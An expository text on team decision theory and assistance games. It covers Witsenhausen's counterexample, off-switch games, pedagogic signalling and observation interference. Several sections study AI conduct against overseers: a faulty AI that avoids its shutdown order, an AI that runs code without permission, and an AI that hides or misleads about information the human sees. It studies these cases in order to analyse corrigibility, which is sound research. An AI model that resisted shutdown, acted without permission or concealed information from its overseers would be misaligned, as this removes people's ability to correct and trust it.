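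One direction is easy to prove. Members with the better information can add the noise themselves and then follow the policies that were best with the worse information. They then get the same payoff as they would with the worse information, so their best policies get at least that. If the noise uses a shared random number, they can fix the number at the value that gives the highest average payoff.

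The theorem would be false without the requirement that the noise be separate. Suppose the state is a pair of digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the action earns 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. Under one information structure, the human sees the first digit and the AI sees the second. The most they can earn on average is 0.75, which they get if the AI acts when it sees a 1 and waits when it sees a 2, and the human permits the action only when she sees a 1. Under another structure, the AI sees nothing and the human learns only whether the digits differ. The AI waits, she permits the action exactly when it is good, and they earn 1 on average. The second structure contains less information in total, since nobody could work out the digits from it. But producing it from the first requires combining the two members' observations to tell the human whether the digits differ,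 which separate noise does not allow.

*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends the ordering to teams of any size and to continuous observations like the plant managers' readings. The ordering leaves many pairs of information structures unranked, including the managers' two, because adding noise to each manager's reading separately can't turn two independent readings into one shared reading, or the reverse. That is why the shared reading could be better when the plants reinforced each other and worse when they interfered.

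The theorem also assumes that the members choose the best pair of policies for whatever information they have. A human who doesn't consider what waiting means can be worse off with better information.

### When the payoff is not exactly shared

All these results assume that the human and the AI maximize the same payoff and start from the same prior. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and that the error may be in the AI's payoff function or prior.

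Carey's example has a parameter θ, known only to the human, that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it. With probability 5% the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human expects a loss no matter what she does. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects more from carrying on. The AI is still uncertain about θ, as the off-switch argument requires, but its payoff function is wrong for one of the two values.

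If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first, then a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path. She then earns 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This fails if the AI can avoid the state in which the order takes effect, since the faulty AI will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too, which earns nothing. Carey also considers giving the AI, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected. That works if avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly worse off, but not if it leaves the AI slightly better off. He concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately from the rest of the system, and that the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such systems within CIRL.

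In team theory, the human and the faulty AI are not a team, so theorems about teams don't predict how well they will do. The File Deletion Game shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone has entered the payoff of modern code on version 1.0 as +5 instead of −5, and the human still permits the code only on version 2.0. The AI now expects 5 from running modern code and 2.5 from waiting, so it runs everything without asking. The true average payoff is (3 − 1 − 5 + 5)/4 = 0.5.

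If the AI instead can't run code without permission, its best policy is to shut itself down on legacy code and wait on modern code, for a payoff of 1.25. Always waiting earns only 1, because the human then lets legacy code run on version 2.0. The sign error does no harm here, because the AI would still rather wait on modern code than shut down. Requiring permission lowers the payoff by 0.5 without the error and raises it by 0.75 with the error, so it raises the expected payoff if the chance of the error is above 40%.

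That threshold is high, but it depends on the size of the harm. If a crash is worth −50 instead of −5, the unrestricted AI with the sign error (now +50 for −50) earns −10.75, and the rule is worth having if the chance of the error is above 4%. The team-optimal pair still earns 1.75 because it never runs modern code on version 1.0. The team-optimal payoff alone therefore doesn't show how much harm the error would do.

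The designers could include the chance of an error in the AI's prior and solve the larger team problem, which would help with errors they have thought of. But Carey argues that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, and that the necessary approximations can have errors of their own. His examples show that uncertainty about what the human wants is not enough to protect her from such errors, but they don't show how often the errors happen, because the numbers are invented.

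The error can also be subtler than a wrong sign. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate when an AI should wait if its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows the value but makes mistakes, mostly when it is close to zero, and a larger β means more mistakes. The AI should wait if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). If an AI has the right payoff function and the right mean but is overconfident and understates σ by half, its threshold for |μ| will be a quarter of what it should be, so it will sometimes fail to wait when it should.

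Agrawal and colleagues then study several AIs that will all receive the same payoff but have different beliefs about what it will be. Each AI might wait if the others were switched off, but when all are running, some may prefer not to wait, unless the combined effect of their actions is just the sum of the separate effects.

### What the payoff leaves out

If the human and the AI share a payoff function u and a prior, the team-optimal pair by definition maximizes the human's payoff, even when the AI sometimes doesn't defer. Garber and colleagues argue that this failure to defer can still matter, because u may be only the closest available approximation to what she acts to maximize, and may not capture all her preferences. They add that most ways of writing down a payoff function can't express some of the more complicated things people want.

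Being asked is one such thing in the File Deletion Game. A person may dislike having code run on her computer without permission, even if it works. The payoff in a PO-OSG can't represent this dislike, because it depends only on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. If each unauthorized run bothered her as much as a loss of c, the pair that earns 1.75 would be worth only 1.75 − c/2 to her, since half of all code is legacy code. If c is above 1, she would be better off with the AI that shuts itself down on legacy code. A modeller who knows about c can add it to the payoff, but cannot do the same for preferences that nobody has thought to write down.

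There may also be no single payoff function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who can't compare some of the options, perhaps because she has several utility functions in mind. For example, she might care about both her files and her computer's stability but be unable to say whether a crash is five or fifty times as bad as a failed deletion. The AI then has no single quantity to maximize, and "team-optimal" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how much worse a crash is.

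So we can use the team model to measure how much payoff the pair loses when the AI defers. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that never runs code without permission lowers the pair's average payoff by 0.5, and one that always waits lowers it by 0.75. Whether to accept such a loss depends on how likely the payoff or prior is to be wrong, how bad the result would be, and how much people value control for its own sake. We can't settle these questions within the model, because it assumes that both agents have the right payoff and prior. Garber and colleagues leave the trade-off to designers, who know where they will use the system.

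*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is one attempt to make that choice in advance. The paper adapts the PO-OSG and gives the AI several objectives in a strict order of priority, chosen to guarantee that the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Because its designers ranked deference above the task, the AI defers even when doing so lowers the payoff it was supposed to share with the human.

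## Witsenhausen's counterexample and implicit signalling

Radner's theorem covers only static teams, but in most control problems an early action affects later observations. Some engineers in the 1960s conjectured that linear policies would be best there too if the costs were quadratic and the noise Gaussian. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) disproved the conjecture with a team of two controllers that each make one decision.

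### Two controllers and one number

Two workers handling a crate on a long rail illustrate Witsenhausen's problem. The first sees exactly where the crate is and may push it. The second sees it only through fog and must lower a hook onto it. They share a penalty that grows with the square of the distance pushed and the square of the distance by which the hook misses.

In symbols, the crate's starting position x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then:

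- The first controller observes x₀ and chooses a push u₁, which moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
- The second controller observes y = x₁ + v, where v is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and chooses u₂.
- The team pays k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The constant k sets how much pushing adds to the cost. The team aims to minimize expected cost, which is the same as maximizing expected payoff if the payoff is the negative of the cost.

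There were good reasons to expect linear policies, in which each action is a fixed multiple of the observation. Engineers had already proved such policies optimal (sometimes with a constant added) for a single controller that remembers all its observations. Radner had proved the same for static teams. In Witsenhausen's problem, if either controller uses a linear policy, the other's best response is linear too. A linear push keeps x₁ normally distributed, so the best estimate of x₁ is a fixed fraction of y. A linear estimate leaves the first controller with a quadratic cost, so the best push is a fixed fraction of x₀.

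### The benchmark numbers

Most work on the problem uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so that kσ = 1. If the first controller does nothing, the second controller's best estimate of the state is 25/26 of its reading, and the total cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller always moves the state to zero, the second has nothing left to estimate, but the total cost is k²σ² = 1.

A linear policy x₁ = αx₀ covers both of these and everything between them. With the second controller's best response, the cost is

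J(α) = (1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²).

Two values of α, 0.958 and 0.042, reach the minimum of 1 − k² = 0.96. The first leaves the state almost unchanged, and the second nearly cancels it. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, calculate that the best linear pair improves on an idle first controller by a fraction k⁴, which here is 0.16%.

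Witsenhausen's alternative is for the first controller to push the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Since the average distance of x₀ from zero is σ√(2/π), or about 3.99, the pushing costs

k² E[(|x₀| − σ)²] = 2k²σ²(1 − √(2/π)) = 2(1 − √(2/π)) ≈ 0.404.

The second controller guesses +5 or −5 from the sign of the reading. It is wrong only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million tries, so the second stage adds less than 0.0001. The total is 0.40, less than half the total for the best linear pair.

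Nobody could find this improvement by changing one policy at a time. Starting from the linear pair with α = 0.958, the four combinations of old and new policies cost:

| | Second controller: linear estimate | Second controller: guesses +5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First controller: linear push** | 0.96 | 10.5 |
| **First controller: pushes to +5 or −5** | 1.37 | 0.40 |

The linear pair is person-by-person optimal because each policy is a best response to the other, even among nonlinear policies. So a designer who starts with linear policies and alternates best responses will never reach a nonlinear policy. One linear pair, with α of about 0.303, has a cost of 1.18, which is higher than the cost of doing nothing, yet neither controller can improve it alone.

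### A message written into the state

In the 0.40 pair, the first controller pushes the crate to one of two places, depending on the sign of x₀, and the second controller can tell which one through the fog. The second controller needs to know only where the crate is now, not x₀ itself. Control theorists call this implicit communication, or signalling. The push is an ordinary action with an ordinary cost, and the second controller can read it only because the team agreed on the two places in advance.

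The improvements on Witsenhausen's pair are easy to understand if we think of the push as a message. The two marks can move inward to about ±4, closer to where the crate usually starts. Zhu and Başar find that this lowers the cost to 0.365. Adding more marks lowers it further. If the marks are a distance d apart and the first controller pushes the crate to the nearest one, the average cost of pushing is about k²d²/12. With d = 6.6 that is 0.145, compared with 0.404 for Witsenhausen's pair. However, the second controller now misreads the mark about once in a thousand tries, when noise of more than 3.3 standard deviations takes the reading closer to the wrong one.

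In 2001, a computer search by Lee, Lau and Ho found the lowest cost with seven marks, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) also found that seven marks were best, with a cost of 0.171. Lee, Lau and Ho reduced the cost to 0.1673 by letting the steps slope slightly. The slope helps because, if the second controller treats every reading near a mark as the mark itself, stopping a little short of it takes less pushing and adds only a tiny error. The first controller's best response is then to push the crate 1/(1 + k²) of the way to the mark, or about 96%.

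Linear policies can do far worse than nonlinear ones when pushing carries a small penalty and the starting position is very uncertain. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives the case k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear pair costs close to 1 and marks about 9.9 apart reduce the cost to 0.0009. Mitter and Sahai had shown in 1999 that the ratio between the linear and nonlinear costs has no upper limit.

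### Why Radner's theorem fails here

For any given x₀ and v, the cost k²u₁² + (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² is a convex function of the two actions, as Radner's theorem requires. But the team isn't static, because a new policy for the first controller changes y, and so changes u₂ even if the second controller's policy stays the same.

As a result, the expected cost is not convex in the policies. The two best linear pairs of policies both have an expected cost of 0.96. When they are averaged, the first controller moves the crate halfway to zero and the second estimates the crate's position as half the reading. If the problem were convex, this average pair would have an expected cost of at most 0.96, but its expected cost is 2.06.

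We can check that the observation is responsible by changing only what the second worker observes. Suppose the second worker looked through the fog *before* the push and observed x₀ + v. The team would then be static, and Radner's theorem would apply. The best policies would be u₁ = −0.49x₀ and u₂ = 0.49y, with a cost of 0.49, and no nonlinear pair could do better. In the original problem, y depends on the push, which makes the best policies harder to find but also allows a cost much lower than 0.49, because the first worker can use the push to send a message.

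Witsenhausen later found a way to rewrite the problem as a static one. The trick is to treat y as pure noise that no policy affects, and then to weight each outcome by how much likelier that reading is when the state is x₁. The weight is exp(x₁y − x₁²/2), so the cost becomes

[ k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − u₂)² ] · exp(x₁y − x₁²/2).

*Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) uses this form to prove that policies restricted to finitely many values can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. But the new cost is no longer convex in the first controller's choice of x₁, so Radner's theorem still doesn't apply.

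Witsenhausen's computer experiments suggested that the problem has a large and possibly infinite number of stationary points. Longer chains have several even among linear policies. Zhu and Başar add a third controller, so the middle one has to read a noisy message and send a new one with the same action. With k² = 0.04 for both pushes and unit noise at both readings, they find three local minima: cancel the state at once, leave nearly everything to the last controller, or share the work. Sharing has the lowest cost of the three only when σ² is between roughly 21.9 and 28.2, and its cost at σ² = 25 is about 0.90. The best linear policies change abruptly at either edge of that range.

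### Which information structures keep linear policies optimal

Whether linear policies are safe depends largely on who knows what when an action affects somebody else's observation. Control theorists distinguish three cases.

An information structure is classical if all actions at a given time use the same data and every later action can use those data too. The standard example is one controller with perfect memory.

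An information structure is partially nested if an agent whose observation depends on another's action also knows everything the other knew when choosing that action. Classical structures meet this condition. Static teams do too, because no agent's action affects any observation.

Witsenhausen called every structure that is not classical "nonclassical", but control theorists now usually reserve the word for structures that are also not partially nested. His problem is nonclassical in both senses, because the push affects y and the second controller doesn't know x₀. The problem would be the same if one person did both jobs but forgot x₀ in between. Witsenhausen lists limited memory and widely separated control stations among the practical sources of nonclassical structures.

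Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear policies are optimal for every partially nested team with linear dynamics, a convex quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. In such a team, if the first agent's action affects the second agent's observation, the second agent knows what the first one knew. It also knows the first agent's policy, which the team fixed in advance, so it can work out the action and subtract its effect from the observation. What remains depends only on chance, so the team is equivalent to a static one, and Radner's theorem applies.

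The benchmark problem shows how much the structure matters:

| What the second controller observes | Information structure | Are linear policies optimal? | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ and x₁ + v | classical | yes | 0 |
| x₀ + v | static, so partially nested | yes | 0.49 |
| x₁ + v | nonclassical | no | unknown, at most 0.167 |

In the first row, the second controller knows x₀ and the policy, so the first controller can leave the crate where it is and the hook never misses.

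Partial nesting is sufficient for linear policies to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (1987), Bansal and Başar studied a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's. They proved that linear policies are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives a term −2u₁u₂. If the second controller had to estimate the starting position instead, the last part of the cost would be (x₀ − u₂)² and the product would disappear. At the benchmark, the first controller should then stretch the state to 1.37 times x₀ so that the noise matters less, which gives a cost of 0.66. The push is still a signal in that problem, and the best signal is linear. Witsenhausen's problem is harder because the push that carries the signal also changes the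 quantity the second controller has to estimate.

### How close anyone has come to the optimum

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of policies exists for any k and σ, but wrote that he didn't know what it was. Nobody has since found it for the benchmark. Zhu and Başar stated in November 2026 that no closed-form solution of the two-stage problem is known.

The best known cost fell quickly once people began searching by computer, and then almost stopped falling. *An ordinal optimization approach to optimal control problems* (1999) reports a solution 50% better than Witsenhausen's. Lee, Lau and Ho's sloping steps followed two years later, with a cost of 0.1673. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) borrows a method for designing codes for noisy channels and reaches 0.16692, an improvement of 0.2%. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control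 via Change of Measure* (2025) uses another numerical method and again finds seven steps to be best, though at a higher cost of 0.1712.

A plateau like this suggests that the searches are near the optimum, but it could also mean that they all get stuck in the same region. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) shows that policies with nearly straight steps are local minima, so small changes to them can't lower the cost. Ruling out a quite different and much better pair of policies requires a lower bound on the cost of every possible pair.

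Grover and colleagues prove that pushing the state to evenly spaced marks always comes within a constant factor of the optimal cost, whatever k and σ are, and they calculate that the factor is at most 8. At the benchmark, this means no pair of policies can have a cost below about 0.02. In their example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the marks give a cost of 0.00089, less than three times the lower bound of 0.00032. If the controllers handle a long list of independent states at once, refined policies come within a factor of 1.3 of the optimal cost.

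Mathematicians have also proved some properties of an optimal policy without finding one. In *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Wu and Verdú (2011) treat the first controller's task as a transport problem: the controller chooses a distribution for x₁ and moves x₀ into that distribution with as little control effort as possible. They prove that the optimal x₁ always increases with x₀, so a policy with exactly flat steps cannot be optimal.

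Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settle when linear policies are optimal. For σ up to ½ they always are. For larger σ they are optimal exactly when k is at least

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark's k. Earlier in 2026, Zhu had derived a condition under which the linear solution is stable against small changes, but Lu and Li point out that this stability doesn't rule out a better policy far from it.

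The first half of Lu and Li's proof starts with linear policies and changes them only for crates that start beyond some distant point. The first controller pushes all of those crates to a single mark, and the second treats any reading close to the mark as the mark itself. Below the threshold, this change always lowers the cost if the point is distant enough. The second half compares every possible distribution of x₁ with a normal one and shows that, at or above the threshold, no pair of policies has a lower cost than the linear pair.

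Because such starts are rare, the improvement can be too small for a computer search to detect. Lu and Li tested 106 combinations of k and σ below the threshold and found a better nonlinear policy for only 39 of them. The 2020 numerical study described k = 1 and σ = 5 as a case where linear policies are known to be optimal, and its calculation also produced linear policies there. By Lu and Li's theorem, these policies are not optimal, though they may be very close.

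Below the threshold, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ under an optimal policy does not approach a limit as x₀ grows, so no formula built from finitely many powers, roots, exponentials and logarithms can describe the policy exactly. Lu and Li conjecture that this will make the exact optimum hard to construct and think numerical approximation may remain the practical approach. Their result doesn't establish how much worse a simple approximation performs, and at the benchmark the true optimum could be anywhere between the lower bound and 0.167.

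### Would it help if the controllers could talk?

Even when controllers can send each other messages, signalling through the state can still be useful, as results reviewed by Grover and colleagues show. Rotkowitz and Lall showed that linear policies are optimal if the controllers have an extremely fast and perfectly reliable channel. But Martins showed that with a noisy channel, nonlinear policies that ignore the channel can beat linear policies that use it. A linear message is a scaled copy of the state, so a weak channel conveys roughly the leading digits, which the second controller can already get from its own noisy observation.

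John Doyle asked whether the counterexample was relevant at all, since linear policies are optimal and easy to find when designers measure performance by the worst case instead of the average. Grover and colleagues reply that the worst-case measure allows for any behaviour of the state and the noise, including the combination most harmful to the controllers. Engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is, however. With a known limit on the noise, policies that push the state to marks can beat linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor, even in the worst case.

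### What carries over to an AI that waits

An AI that waits in the off-switch game also signals through an ordinary action, and as with the marks on the rail, what the action means depends on the policy that produced it. The table of four costs shows designers the risk of changing one policy without the other. When only one controller adopts the better convention, the team does worse than before, even though both controllers have the same goal.

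The details of Witsenhausen's problem apply less well to the off-switch game. His first controller can choose from a continuum of pushes and use as many marks as justify the effort. The AI in the off-switch game has only three options, so the distinction between linear and nonlinear policies is meaningless there.

Another difference is that Witsenhausen's first controller incurs a penalty for every push, while waiting in Garber and colleagues' game carries none. The controller therefore has to trade the clarity of its message against the size of the penalty. Tong's warehouse robot is closer to Witsenhausen's controller because it incurs a penalty for each request.

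The off-switch game with private information is also nonclassical, since the AI's choice determines whether the human gets a request, and she doesn't know what the AI has observed. But one can rewrite that game as a static team without changing its payoffs, whereas Witsenhausen's problem becomes static only with the extra weighting factor, which destroys its convexity. An AI that could adjust the proposed action would be more like his first controller. It might, for example, replace its best plan with one of a few standard plans that are somewhat worse but that its supervisor recognizes immediately.

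## Actions that inform in assistance games

Witsenhausen's first controller pushes the crate partly to tell the second controller where the crate is. In an assistance game, the human can likewise use her ordinary actions to tell the AI what she wants, and the AI can use its actions to tell her what it has observed.

### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

People often teach a robot by doing the task while it watches. Designers usually assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as she can, as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing so is not always her best policy, even when the robot makes this assumption about her.

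In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If the human ignores the robot, she makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, a robot that expects this will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 more. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each.

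When θ is 0.49, two staples earn 1.02 immediately, and one of each earns 1. But two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make a batch worth 50. She should give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. More generally, if θ is at least a half, two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ and one of each leads to 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's best response doesn't change, so the new policies are in equilibrium. Their expected payoff is 69.27, compared with 69 when she ignores the robot.

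Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two kinds of simulated demonstrator on a grid. The demonstrator steered a robot for half the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The value of a square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 known points, and the robot had to infer how much each point mattered. On one grid with two valuable areas, a demonstrator who maximized her own payoff went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator visited both areas. Across 500 random sets of values, the robot made more accurate estimates and lost less payoff after instructive demonstrations.

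The loss was smallest when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random. If it expects perfection, the demonstrator can't use the perfect route to show which values she holds, because many sets of values share that route.

Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others knew that another person would watch them to learn which colours were safe. The teachers took detours across safe colours and returned an average of 1.38 times to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned more from the teachers'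 routes, even though it was built on the assumption that nobody was teaching.

### Pedagogic action and pragmatic interpretation

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses two terms from research on human teaching and language. A human acts pedagogically if she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot about her goal. A robot interprets her actions pragmatically if it takes this into account, just as a listener considers why a speaker chose one phrase over another. A literal robot assumes she acts as if she were alone.

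With a pragmatic robot, even doing nothing can be informative, as when the AI waits in the off-switch game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both recipes need meat and bread, so the robot would learn little from seeing her add either. In the best pair of policies, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes for soup.

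In a similar kitchen with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculate that a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot make the right dish 97% of the time if the human is slightly noisy. A literal robot and a human who acts as if alone succeed 46% of the time. If the human is perfectly rational, the success rates are 100% and 71%. In each pair, the human behaves as the robot expects.

Fisac and colleagues also point out that a game can have more than one such equilibrium. Pressing a red button could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue object", though people would probably find the first more natural.

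### The belief ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how badly literal interpretation can fail in a game with only two goals. One block already stands on top of another. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The human wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top. Each new block scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

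| Human's block | Robot's block | Payoff if she wants wide | Payoff if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. A perfectly rational human who acts as if alone will always start at the side for the wide shape. For the tall shape she can start in either place, so the literal robot assumes that she starts at the side half the time. After it sees a side block, its probability for the wide shape is

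b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is 1/3. The robot expects 0.67 from adding its block at the side and 1.33 from adding it on top, so it puts the block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a side block. A human who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it, whatever she does. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below a half.

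Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, since the formula already assumes perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term because the human has no action that would correct it.

The policies are nevertheless person-by-person optimal. With b = 0.2 the pair earns 1.6 on average, although a better pair earns 2.

### One round of best responses

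Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find the better pair by adding a little noise. They assume the human expects the literal robot to make mistakes sometimes, and more often when the robot expects them to matter less. At one of their noise settings, b = 0.2, the robot mistakenly adds its block at the side 34% of the time after a side block, but mistakenly adds another on top only 12% of the time after a top block.

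If she wants the wide shape, she should start at the side, because a mistake would then give her what she wants. If she wants the tall shape, she should start on top, because the robot is then less likely to spoil it. A pragmatic robot works this out and knows her goal after one move, however small b was at the start. The pair then earns 2 whichever shape she wants.

The resulting policy for the robot is very simple. It always adds its block at the side, and her block determines the shape.

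If the human expected the literal robot never to make mistakes, she would be indifferent between her two moves, and her choice would tell a pragmatic robot nothing new. The poor pair of policies is like the bad equilibrium in the original off-switch game, which the human would have a reason to leave if accidents happened even occasionally. But as she expects fewer mistakes, her preference weakens, and she must act on it more precisely for the signal to be clear.

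This single round of best responses reaches a team-optimal pair in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, no action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal is also best under another. After any such action, the pair must also still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning. The time needed to check these conditions and compute the policies grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each agent has.

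The conditions require at least as many human actions as goals, which rules out the office supplies game because it has three actions and infinitely many values of θ. Signalling also loses some value in that game, since a human with θ = 0.49 would do slightly better by not making one of each item. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one action is best for several goals to future work.

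### When the best assistant hides something

An AI's actions can also make the human's observations less informative. Emmons and colleagues say that an AI's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but given the human a more informative observation. As in Blackwell's ordering, one observation is less informative than another if it is a noisy version of it.

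"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that an AI never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it has no private information. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation fails half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she should not run it. If the AI turns logging on first, she can run the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant in this example therefore turns logging on, which lets the human see when it has failed.

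Private information changes this. Suppose a human asks an AI for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those work with her other software. The AI knows which ones work, but she doesn't. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then chooses a version to install, and the pair earns a reward of 1 if it works.

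The AI should remove every version that won't work. If only one of four versions works, the human has a 25% chance of picking it from the full list but is certain to pick it from the shortened one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI interferes in every team-optimal pair of policies in this game. The human doesn't need to know any signaling code, because she can choose from the list as though nobody had changed it.

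This seems to conflict with the principle that free information can't hurt a team that uses it well. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the AI's whole policy instead of each removal separately. If the human knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can infer from the shortened list which versions do, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. That knowledge is more useful to her than the information the removals hide.

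They prove that every assistance game has a team-optimal pair in which the AI's policy, judged as a whole, does not interfere. Like the earlier result on better information, the proof relies on the fact that the human can always add the missing noise herself. The theorem assumes that the human responds optimally to the AI's policy. If she doesn't, the AI may have reasons to interfere even when we judge its policy as a whole.

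One reason for an AI to mislead the person it assists is to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers built around ordinary processors, and the AI will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips. If she picks the machine she likes better, the AI learns nothing about the later choice. But if the AI made one of the two look like a graphics machine, her pick could reveal her preference. She could also signal her preference without being misled, for example by choosing the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary", but few people would think of doing that.

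Another reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual lists the right setting and its value, while a summary lists only the right setting. In the noise model that Emmons and colleagues use, she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, she gets 3.86 on average. With the summary, she values the right setting at its average of 4, so she makes fewer mistakes overall and gets 3.93 on average.

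To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game 30,000 times for each combination of settings. There are five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for each product, and the AI sees the other number for some products. The AI can hide products before the human chooses. When the AI had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more products it did best to hide. If the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product.

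We can calculate the case in which the AI sees its number for every product and the human always picks the visible product with the highest number of her own:

| Products the AI hides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

Hiding two or three products works best because it removes poor options but still lets her use what she knows. If she could see all ten numbers, she would earn 1.48. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to interfere to share its private information if it can send the human unlimited free messages. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

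### Should the robot assume that she is teaching?

A pragmatic robot draws stronger conclusions from a human's actions than a literal robot does, so it can make worse mistakes if she isn't trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. A pedagogic human would have walked on the grass to show that it was, so a pragmatic robot concludes that it isn't. But a human who isn't teaching might take the pavement half the time even if the grass is allowed. A literal robot that initially assigned a 50% chance to the grass being allowed would still assign it a one-in-three chance after seeing her take the pavement.

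Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be a human who acts as if alone and R₀ the literal robot, whose policy is the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the pragmatic robot, whose policy is the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to its own human, and the middle one follows from the definition of H₁. So if the robot is wrong about the human, it's safer for it to be literal. The block game with b = 0.2 gives these average payoffs:

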